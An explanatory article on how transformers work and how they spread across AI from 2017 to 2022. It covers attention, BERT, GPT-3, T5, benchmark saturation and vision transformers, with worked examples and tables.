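# How fast transformer-based AI spread and improved, 2017 to 2022, and what the record says about forecasting

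## What a transformer is and how progress is counted

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the design as a tool for machine translation. By the end of 2022 transformers led in language and computer code and had set records with images, speech and proteins. Before transformers, researchers in these areas mostly used networks built for their own kind of data. Image researchers used convolutional networks, which start from small patches and build up to the whole image. Researchers working with text and sound used recurrent networks, which read one element after another. The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory).

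Whether all this happened fast, and whether anyone could have forecast it, depends on what one measures.

### Tokens

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Translation networks of the mid-2010s typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside it. Word pieces solve this problem because they can be combined into new words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a compression method called byte pair encoding to choose the pieces. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new symbol. In the paper's toy example, the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". After four merges, the symbols include "low" and a word-final "er", so the unseen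 word "lower" can be split into those two pieces. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 such tokens for English and German.

Transformers can also process data other than text. A token can be a square of an image or an amino acid in a protein, and much of the work of applying transformers to a new field was deciding what to use as tokens.

The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the base model of 2017). Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the tokens are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way. So the model adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position.

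### Attention, step by step

A word's meaning depends on the words around it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. "It" means the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, so one fixed vector for "it" cannot represent both meanings. Attention gives each token a new vector, which is a weighted average of information from the tokens around it, and most of the mechanism is used to compute the weights.

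Each token's vector passes through three matrices, whose entries training sets, and comes out as three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and a larger result means a closer match. The layer divides each score by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and keys and values likewise in K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

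Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In this example, a transformer updates "sleeps" in the three-token sequence "the cat sleeps". The numbers are invented, with d = 4 and a query of (1, 2, 0, 1) for "sleeps".

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
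| sleeps | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The weights come from e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum of 11.11. The new vector for "sleeps" is 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or about (2.75, 0.58). About two thirds of the weight goes to "cat", the subject of the verb. In Calvin University's *Self-Attention* (2026), a classroom exercise, students do a similar calculation but divide each score by the total instead of using softmax. That works for the exercise but would fail if a score were negative.

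The division by √d matters for training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores spread out as d grows. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, which weakens the signal that training uses to adjust the network. Vaswani and colleagues presented this explanation as a suspicion, not a finding. In the example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87.

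A real layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own three matrices. The original 2017 translation model had eight such "heads" in each layer, with d = 64. The layer joins their outputs and then passes each token through a small ordinary neural network. A transformer is a stack of these layers, and the original model had six in each half.

### Why training runs in parallel, and what attention costs

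A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text it has processed. It computes the summary at position 100 from the token at position 100 and the summary at position 99, which depends on the one at position 98. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, no matter how many processors are available.

In an attention layer, no output depends on another output of the same layer. The queries, keys and values for all positions are available together, so a few large matrix multiplications can process the whole sequence at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) very well. When a model is trained to predict the next token, later tokens must be hidden so that it can't simply copy the answer. The layer does this by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The model can then be trained on a prediction at every position in one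 pass over a text. Text generation lacks this advantage because each new token depends on those before it, so a trained model still writes one token at a time.

The distance between tokens also matters less in a transformer. In a recurrent network, information from the first token must pass through 999 intermediate summaries to reach the thousandth, whereas attention connects the two directly.

Attention compares each token with every token in the sequence, so a sequence of n tokens has n² query–key pairs, and doubling the length quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d², where d now stands for the full length of a token's vector. With d = 512, a sentence of 50 tokens takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. At 5,000 tokens, attention takes more,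 12.8 billion against 1.3 billion. Memory use also grows with n², because the standard method stores an n-by-n table of weights. This hardly mattered for text in 2017, because sentences are short, but it was close to prohibitive for images. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes the usual solution, which is to make each token a square of 16 by 16 pixels. That puts 256 pixels in each token and cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 65,536.

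### Pretraining, benchmarks and saturation

Transformers have very few built-in assumptions about data, whereas convolutional and recurrent networks assume, for instance, that nearby pixels or words belong together. In a survey of transformer variants, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) link this to the design's flexibility and to its main weakness, which is that a transformer trained on a small dataset tends to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones.

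Pretraining is the common remedy. Developers first train the network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it briefly on the task of interest. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a transformer on unlabelled text, added a single output layer for each task, and reported the best results to date on eleven language tasks. Those eleven records came from one idea and one kind of model, so counting them as eleven separate advances overstates progress.

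In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The model with the best score is called "state of the art", and a new best score is a record. They mostly criticise how people interpret these scores. Results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, came to be treated as measures of "vision", and results on GLUE, a set of English tests, as measures of "language understanding", although the makers of both chose tasks largely by what was available. The criticism is fair, since a record on ImageNet shows only that a model sorts ImageNet's photographs better than earlier models did.

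A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the maximum the test allows. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that the maximum can be below 100%, because test sets contain wrong labels and even a perfect model would be marked wrong on those items.

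Akhtar and colleagues also propose an index of benchmark saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its statistical error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which is 1 when the leaders are tied. By this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. I would not rely on that count, because it depends heavily on how one estimates the error.

 

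The index treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so that very large tests do not dominate. If the leaders on such a test score 92% and 90%, the index is about 0.78, in the "high" band, but it would be practically zero if the formula used all 10,000 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. The index measures only how tightly the leaders cluster, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

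The difference matters because scores that have stagnated can rise again. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories from vision and language benchmarks by shape. In 460 the best score rose steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it stayed flat for a time and then jumped.

### Three meanings of pace

"Pace" can refer to breadth, level or inputs. Breadth is the number of fields in which transformers are used or perform best. In 2021, Lin and colleagues listed language, vision, audio, chemistry and the life sciences. Level is how good the best scores are. Inputs are the money, people's time and training compute that developers use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.

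These measures don't always move together. The 2017 model beat the best earlier English–German translation system with less than a third of its training compute, so level rose while inputs fell. Breadth can grow while the technology barely changes, if researchers apply an existing design in new fields. Once a benchmark is saturated, inputs can grow with no visible gain in level. Where level rises regularly with inputs, researchers fit formulas known as scaling laws.

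Gains in accuracy scores are also hard to compare. A rise from 80% to 90% halves the error rate, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second looks half as large on a chart.

Measuring the breadth of transformer use requires dates. A field's first use is the earliest paper that applied a transformer in it, and its first record is the earliest paper in which a transformer gave the best published result on one of the field's main benchmarks. The lag is the time from June 2017 to either paper. These measures are less exact than they sound.

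The measured lag depends on which date is used. Quanta Magazine dates the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, to a conference in May 2021, a lag of 47 months. The preprint had been online since October 2020, which makes the lag 40 months. The date of the first public version is the better choice because other researchers can build on a result from that day, but it has to be used for every field. Scores can also differ between versions of a paper. For English–German translation, the conference abstract of *Attention Is All You Need* reports a score of 27.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the current preprint reports 28.4.

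The boundaries of a field are just as unclear. Vaswani and colleagues tested their model on parsing English sentences into grammatical trees in the paper that introduced it, so parsing has a lag of zero if it counts as its own field, but adds nothing to breadth if it counts as part of language. It is also not always clear what counts as a transformer. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has "transformer components", and that the top ImageNet model at the start of 2022 combined a transformer with a convolutional network. A strict definition would exclude both. First-use dates also tend to be too late, because finding an overlooked paper can only move them earlier.

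Growth in inputs is usually summarized by a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. A quantity that doubles every 200 days therefore grows by 2^(365/200) = 2^1.825, or about 3.5 times a year. Over 2,000 days, roughly the span from June 2017 to the end of 2022, it doubles ten times and grows by a factor of about 1,000. If the doubling time were 250 days, the yearly factor would be 2.8 and the total only 256, so a modest error in a doubling time becomes a large one over five years. The formula suits compute and spending, which can keep doubling for years, but not accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%.

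## 2017 to mid-2020: from machine translation to GPT-3

### The translation results of 2017

Before the transformer, translation researchers added attention to recurrent networks. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported a record English–German score of 23.0 BLEU by combining eight separately trained networks into an ensemble. By the spring of 2017, the best ensembles scored about 26.4. Vaswani and colleagues then introduced the transformer, which used attention without recurrence. They trained on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French pairs, and compared their results with those of GNMT, a recurrent system built from LSTMs, and ConvS2S, a convolutional system.

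| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model had 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The big model had 213 million parameters and took 3.5 days. Even the base model beat the best earlier ensemble at translating into German, using about one twenty-third as much training compute as the ensemble.

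The compute figures are estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed, 9.5 trillion operations per second for a P100. For the big model, that gives 302,400 seconds × 8 × 9.5 trillion, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The other systems ran on different chips with different assumed speeds, which could account for small gaps in that column but much less easily for a factor of 23.

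The French results were weaker. The base model scored below both of its single-model rivals. The paper gives the big model's score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its text. At 41.0 it would still be the best single model, but both ensembles would beat it. Training it took about a fiftieth of the compute used for either ensemble. On parsing, the transformer scored 92.7 with extra training data, against 93.3 for the best recurrent system.

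Within about two years, the recurrent translator was outdated. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a suite of standard tests for how quickly computers train neural networks. The suite's designers included GNMT, a recurrent translator, even though it was less accurate than the transformer, because they wanted one recurrent network to represent the others in use.

### GPT-1 and BERT

A translation system learns from millions of sentence pairs, but most language tasks have far fewer labelled examples. One task in the GLUE benchmark has only 2,500. Unlabelled text is plentiful, and researchers had already pretrained recurrent networks on it, most successfully with ELMo. In 2018 OpenAI pretrained a transformer the same way, and the model later became known as GPT-1.

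GPT-1 has 12 layers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). It has about 110 million parameters, fewer than the big translation model of the year before. OpenAI trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of books with 800 million words, to predict the next token, so the model could use only the tokens to the left of the one it was predicting. OpenAI then fine-tuned the network separately for each task.

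GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, which combines nine tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. The gain over earlier work was modest. Devlin and colleagues, who leave out one faulty test, list averages of 75.1 for GPT-1, 74.0 for the best earlier result on each task, and 71.0 for a recurrent network with ELMo. The more lasting change was that one network, with minimal additions, replaced many designs made for single tasks.

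BERT, which Google researchers published in October 2018, addressed a weakness in GPT-1's objective, which was to predict each word from only the words before it. To find the answer to a question in a passage, a system needs the words on both sides of each word. But if a network uses both sides while predicting every word, it has indirect access to the word it is predicting, because the first layer adds information about that word to its neighbours' vectors and the second layer carries it back. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid some of the words and trained the network to predict only those.

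Their example is the sentence "my dog is hairy". The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and here it has picked "hairy". It then does one of three things:

- In 80% of cases it replaces the word with a blank, so the network reads "my dog is" and a blank.
- In 10% it substitutes a random word, for instance "my dog is apple".
- In 10% it leaves the word alone.

In all three cases the correct output is "hairy". The network turns its final vector for the fourth position into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the training error is −ln p, where p is the probability of "hairy". The error is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and falls to 1.6 when p rises to 0.2. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce this error over billions of words. In a text of 512 tokens, the program picks about 77 and replaces about 61 of those with blanks.

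The random and unchanged words are included because later tasks contain no blanks. Since any word might be the wrong one, the network has to maintain a useful vector for every position. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from somewhere else. The final model got this right 97% to 98% of the time.

The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters. Google pretrained it on BooksCorpus and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, which took four days on 64 of the company's TPU chips. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above GPT-1. On SQuAD, a test in which the system marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, an ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. An earlier system had already passed the human score of 91.2 with 91.7.

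BERT was trained on four times as much text as GPT-1, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. For a fairer test, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model of the same size on BERT's data and compared it with a masked-word model, both without the second objective. The left-to-right model scored only 0.5 points lower on film reviews and 1.8 lower on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it lost 9 points on recognising paraphrases and 10 on SQuAD. The benefit of reading the text on both sides of a word therefore varied greatly by task.

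Larger networks were more accurate even where labelled data was scarce. On the paraphrase test, which has 3,600 training examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a three-layer network to 87.8% with the 24-layer one.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. Anyone who downloaded the pretrained model could reproduce any result in the paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. *Multimodal Deep Learning* describes what followed as a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models.

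### GPT-2 and T5

OpenAI kept the left-to-right objective for GPT-2 (2019) but made the model much larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. The new idea was to skip fine-tuning and state the task in the input. For example, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes getting a summary by adding "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) after an article and letting the model continue. The training data included web pages where a summary follows those letters, so a summary is a likely continuation.

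*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model could do several tasks without any update to its parameters, though it did most of them badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that this approach got 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, where the best fine-tuned system scored above 90. One odd result suggested that more was possible. GPT-2 could translate a little between French and English, apparently because 10 megabytes of French had slipped through when OpenAI filtered other languages out of the training text.

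In Google's T5 (October 2019), Raffel and colleagues kept fine-tuning but gave every task the same format, with text as both input and output. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should produce "Das ist gut." It expressed yes-or-no judgements as words and similarity ratings as strings such as "2.6". One model with one training procedure could then handle translation, summarization, question answering and classification.

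T5's pretraining resembles BERT's, except that the model writes out the missing words. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the training program might replace "for inviting" and "last" with numbered placeholders. The correct output is then the first placeholder followed by "for inviting", and the second followed by "last". The training text was about 750 gigabytes of web pages that Raffel and colleagues had cleaned with simple rules. For instance, they kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and they threw out every page with a curly bracket because such pages often contained computer code.

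The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks, and bigger versions did better throughout. On GLUE the five sizes scored as follows:

| Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 |

The training recipe mattered as well as size. Raffel and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens twice, once with their first recipe and once with their final one. The model scored 84.8 on GLUE with the first recipe and 86.0 with the final one.

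T5 set no record in translation, the transformer's original task. It scored 32.1 BLEU for English–German, below the record of 33.8. Raffel and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining only on English text, and note that the best translation systems also trained on additional machine-translated sentence pairs. In a smaller experiment with a 220-million-parameter model, skipping pretraining lowered the GLUE score from 83.3 to 66.2 but left the score unchanged at 39.8 on English–French translation, which has millions of labelled pairs.

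### GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 and was also trained to predict the next token. It has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. Of these, 60% came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which they had filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages that other websites had linked to. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates GPT-3 to July 2020, but the preprint was public in May.

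Brown and colleagues tested the model without fine-tuning, in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt (the text the model has to continue) contains only an instruction. The one-shot setting adds one solved example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100.

One test of GPT-3 inserts a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word, and GPT-3 has to recover the original word. The last line of the prompt might be "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =". In the few-shot setting, 100 solved examples come before that line, each with a scrambled word, an equals sign and the original word. As in training, GPT-3 computes a probability for every possible next token. Attention lets the final position draw on all the earlier lines, where the original word always follows the equals sign, so "succession" becomes a likely continuation. The model's parameters don't change,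 and nothing carries over to the next prompt. GPT-3 solved 8% of these problems with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100.

This is called in-context learning, but it is unclear how much of it is learning. The model might pick up a new task from the prompt, or it might recognise one it met in training. Brown and colleagues leave the question open, but note that scrambled words of this kind are unlikely to be common on the web. Oddly, GPT-3 could almost never spell a reversed word forwards. Its tokens are mostly pieces of words, so it does not process the letters directly.

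GPT-3's strongest result was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size added only 1.5 points on this test and argued that further scaling was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. It scored 76.2% with no examples, which accounts for less than half of that gain. The other ten points came from examples that presented the task as filling in a blank, which made clear that the answer had to be a single word.

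On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% from memory, against 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.9%, up from GPT-2's 4% but below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned T5 that also answered from memory. On SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8, about 17 points below the best fine-tuned model. It did no better than chance on the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

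GPT-3 set fewer benchmark records than T5, but it was important because it needed so little data for each task. The large BERT model scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning on 125,000 labelled examples, and GPT-3 beat that score with 32 examples per task. A person with a new task could write a few lines of text instead of collecting a dataset and training a separate copy of the model.

Most of this came from scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 had over 100 times the parameters of GPT-2 and 14 times the training text, and that participants in the discussions it summarises found it remarkable that so much came from increasing size and data. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up, to measure how performance changed with scale. Prediction error fell smoothly with training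 compute, close to an existing scaling law, and the average score on 42 benchmarks also rose smoothly. Individual skills could improve much more abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of two-digit additions, while the full model solved all of them and 80% of three-digit ones. Memorised answers can't account for this, because only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text in the forms that Brown and colleagues searched for. Extrapolating the benchmark average in 2020 would therefore have predicted later averages roughly correctly without predicting the jump in arithmetic.

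People also found it hard to recognise GPT-3's writing. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 Americans short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3. The readers identified the source correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 86% when a deliberately bad model wrote the machine-generated articles.

Some of GPT-3's scores may be too high. Its training text came from the open web, which contains some test questions, and a programming error left some of them in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues compared results on clean and contaminated questions instead. They found that contamination had little effect on most tests, marked a few results as doubtful and withheld others.

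### How soon GLUE and SuperGLUE filled up

GLUE, a set of nine language tests, appeared in 2018. Its top score rose from GPT-1's 72.8 to BERT's 80.5 that October and T5's 90.3 a year later. The record just before T5 was 89.4, so by then the leaders were competing for single points. One of the tests asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In 2018, every submitted system scored below the 65.1% that a system would get by always giving the most common answer. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues gave that answer throughout and left the test out of their comparison. T5 scored 94.5%, close to the human 95.9%, using extra training data and a version of the question that asked for the noun itself.

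SuperGLUE followed in 2019 and was designed to outlast GLUE. Its tasks were chosen to be too hard for the systems of the time but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0. By October of that year the record was 84.6, and T5 raised it to 88.9, less than a point below the human score of 89.8, in under ten months from the benchmark's release.

Near-human averages hide large differences between tests. T5 scored well above people on the two reading tests, which made Raffel and colleagues suspect that the scoring favoured machines. People scored 100% and T5 about 94% on two other tests, one on choosing the more plausible cause or effect and one on resolving pronouns. The averages are also noisy. One SuperGLUE task has only 56 validation examples, and its score varied by about three points between identical training runs. The averages alone therefore cannot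 show exactly when either benchmark became saturated. None of the benchmarks in this section still tests leading systems, so their scores are useful only as history.

### Counting the takeover in abstracts

Famous models may not be representative of ordinary research. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) examined 39,116 papers from 2013 to 2022 in the language section of arXiv, an online preprint archive. The share of transformers rose from 0% to 47% over that period. The share of recurrent models peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022.

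Software screened and labelled those papers, and no person read them all. A keyword filter first selected the papers on the relevant topic. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then labelled each one from its title and abstract, recording what type of network the paper used, whether the method assumed recurrence, whether the paper disputed that assumption, and whether it reported problems with it. The model was instructed to use no outside knowledge and to support its labels with exact quotations. A second model, from Google, labelled the abstracts again as a check.

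Weaknesses in the procedure make the percentages less reliable. In a hand check of 50 papers, only 72% of those that passed the filter should have passed. Abstracts often don't name the network, and a language model trained in the 2020s may interpret a vague 2017 abstract in light of later developments in its training data. The quotations reduce that risk but don't remove it.

Two people labelled about 100 abstracts for comparison with the language models' labels. Where both thought the question applied, they agreed 92% of the time on whether a method relied on recurrence. The models' majority label matched the final human label in 88% of the relevant cases and 74% of all cases, so most mistakes were about which papers to count. This check covered reliance on recurrence, but the 47% figure depends on a different label, the type of network.

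Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also don't state whether the shares refer to all the papers or only to those that passed the filter. The ratio of transformer papers to recurrent papers avoids that problem, and by 2022 it was nearly seven to one. Errors of the size found in the human check could shift that ratio but could hardly reverse it. It measures what researchers wrote about, not which systems companies were running.

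Counting papers that contain the word "transformer" would be simpler, but it would miss about three-quarters of the papers whose methods depart from recurrence.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that the change could be detected in abstracts before it happened. Their signal, the share of papers that assume recurrence, crossed its warning threshold in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the transformer appeared. It did so because recurrent networks were more popular than ever, with the share having risen to about 62% from a baseline of around 20%. A forecaster who saw the signal in 2016 would have learned that the field had settled on recurrence, and would have had no reason to expect a design without it.

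## 2018 to 2021: images, sound, proteins and games

Outside language, researchers first had to choose tokens that kept the computation for attention manageable, because it grows with the square of the number of tokens. Many also kept part of an older network, which makes it harder to tell how much the transformer contributed to their results.

### Images as pixels and grids

*Image Transformer*, by Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, was the first application of the transformer to images. It appeared in February 2018, eight months after the transformer was introduced. Its model generated images one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Each token was the red, green or blue intensity of one pixel, a whole number from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore became 3,072 tokens, with 9.4 million query–key pairs. To reduce computation, the model compared each token only with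 a block of nearby ones.

Benchmarks for this task measure, in bits, how well a model predicts the next intensity. Guessing blindly among 256 values scores 8 bits. On small ImageNet pictures, the best earlier model scored 3.83 bits, and Image Transformer set a record of 3.77, less than 2% lower.

OpenAI returned to modelling images pixel by pixel in June 2020 with Image GPT, described in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* by Chen, Radford and colleagues. The researchers shrank each picture to between 32 and 64 pixels a side and reduced its colours to a palette of 512, so that one token could represent a whole pixel. A network like GPT-2 then learned to predict the next pixel without any labels. A simple classifier using the network's internal vectors sorted 72% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. The best convolutional networks scored above 88%, but they were trained with labels throughout.

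*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, May 2020) introduced Facebook's DETR, a system for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a photograph and naming it. DETR kept a convolutional network to turn the photograph into a coarse grid of vectors, and used each cell as a token. A photograph of 800 by 1,066 pixels gave 25 × 34 = 850 tokens. The second half of the transformer started from 100 learned vectors, each of which produced either one box or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm matched boxes to real objects one to one, so a second box around the same dog counted as an error. Earlier detectors needed a separate hand-written step to discard such duplicates.

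DETR scored 42 out of 100 on COCO, the standard detection benchmark, matching a carefully tuned version of the established convolutional detector. DETR did better on large objects and worse on small ones. In March 2021, Swin became the first transformer to set the COCO record, with 58.7. Swin restricts attention to small windows of the image and shifts the windows from layer to layer.

### The Vision Transformer

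In October 2020 a Google team dropped both the pixels and the convolutional network. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into squares and gave the squares to a nearly standard transformer. The number of tokens is N = HW/P², where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the side of a square. For a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel squares:

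- Each side holds 224/16 = 14 squares, so the image has 14 × 14 = 196.
- Each square contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour. A trained matrix turns them into the token's vector.
- The model adds one extra token with no image content, which makes 197. After the last layer, the classifier uses only this token's vector.

With one token per pixel, the same image would have 50,176 tokens. Smaller squares show finer detail but require more computation. Squares 8 pixels wide would give 784 tokens, and about 16 times as many pairs of tokens as squares 16 pixels wide.

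As with text, the model adds a position vector to each token. These vectors start with no information about where a square lies in the image. After training, neighbouring squares had similar vectors, as did squares in the same row or column, so the network had learned the layout of a picture from examples. Position vectors designed for two dimensions did not significantly improve results.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi had already applied full attention to squares of 2 by 2 pixels in November 2019, but squares that small work only for small images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added scale, pretraining on up to 303 million labelled images from JFT, a private Google collection. They compared the results with two convolutional systems, BiT-L and Noisy Student. VTAB in the table below is a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each.

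| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet (%) | VTAB (%) | Pretraining cost (TPU core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Huge | 303 million | 88.55 | 77.63 | 2,500 |
| Vision Transformer, Large | 303 million | 87.76 | 76.28 | 680 |
| Vision Transformer, Large | 14 million | 85.30 | 72.72 | 230 |
| BiT-L (convolutional) | 303 million | 87.54 | 76.29 | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million, without labels | 88.4 | – | 12,300 |

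The transformer's ImageNet record beat another convolutional system's 88.5% by only about 0.05 points, or 25 of the 50,000 test photographs, and accuracy varied by nearly that much between identical fine-tuning runs. The saving in compute was much clearer, since the transformer used about a fifth as much as Noisy Student. Differences in training schedules could explain part of that gap, so the team also trained transformers and convolutional networks on the same data under similar conditions. The transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute to reach the same accuracy.

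This advantage depended on the amount of data. When the team pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the convolutional networks outperformed the transformers, and the Large transformer did worse than the smaller Base version. With 14 million images, Large and Base were about equal. The larger models showed their full benefit only with 303 million. In a second experiment, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million.

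The convolutional networks did better on small datasets because of their built-in assumptions. These networks apply each small filter across the whole image, so a filter that detects an ear in one corner also detects it in the others. With enough examples, a transformer can learn to do this, and the built-in assumptions can even hurt performance.

Better training techniques reduced the need for data. The Base model scored about 78% when trained only on ImageNet. Two months later Touvron, Cord and colleagues, in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained a network of the same size on the same images and reached 83.1%, mainly by distorting and mixing the training pictures more heavily. People could now use the design without access to Google's collection, and training took less than three days on a single machine.

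### Hiding most of the picture

BERT had learned from unlabeled text by filling in hidden words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried the same method on images by hiding small squares of each one. Their Base model reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, two percentage points better than training from scratch but four points worse than pretraining with labels.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (November 2021), He, Chen and colleagues at Meta made the idea work by hiding 75% of the squares, compared with BERT's 15% of tokens. According to State of AI (2022), an annual survey of the field by two investors, they hid more because a few missing pixels are trivial to fill in from their neighbours, while a missing word can make a sentence nonsensical.

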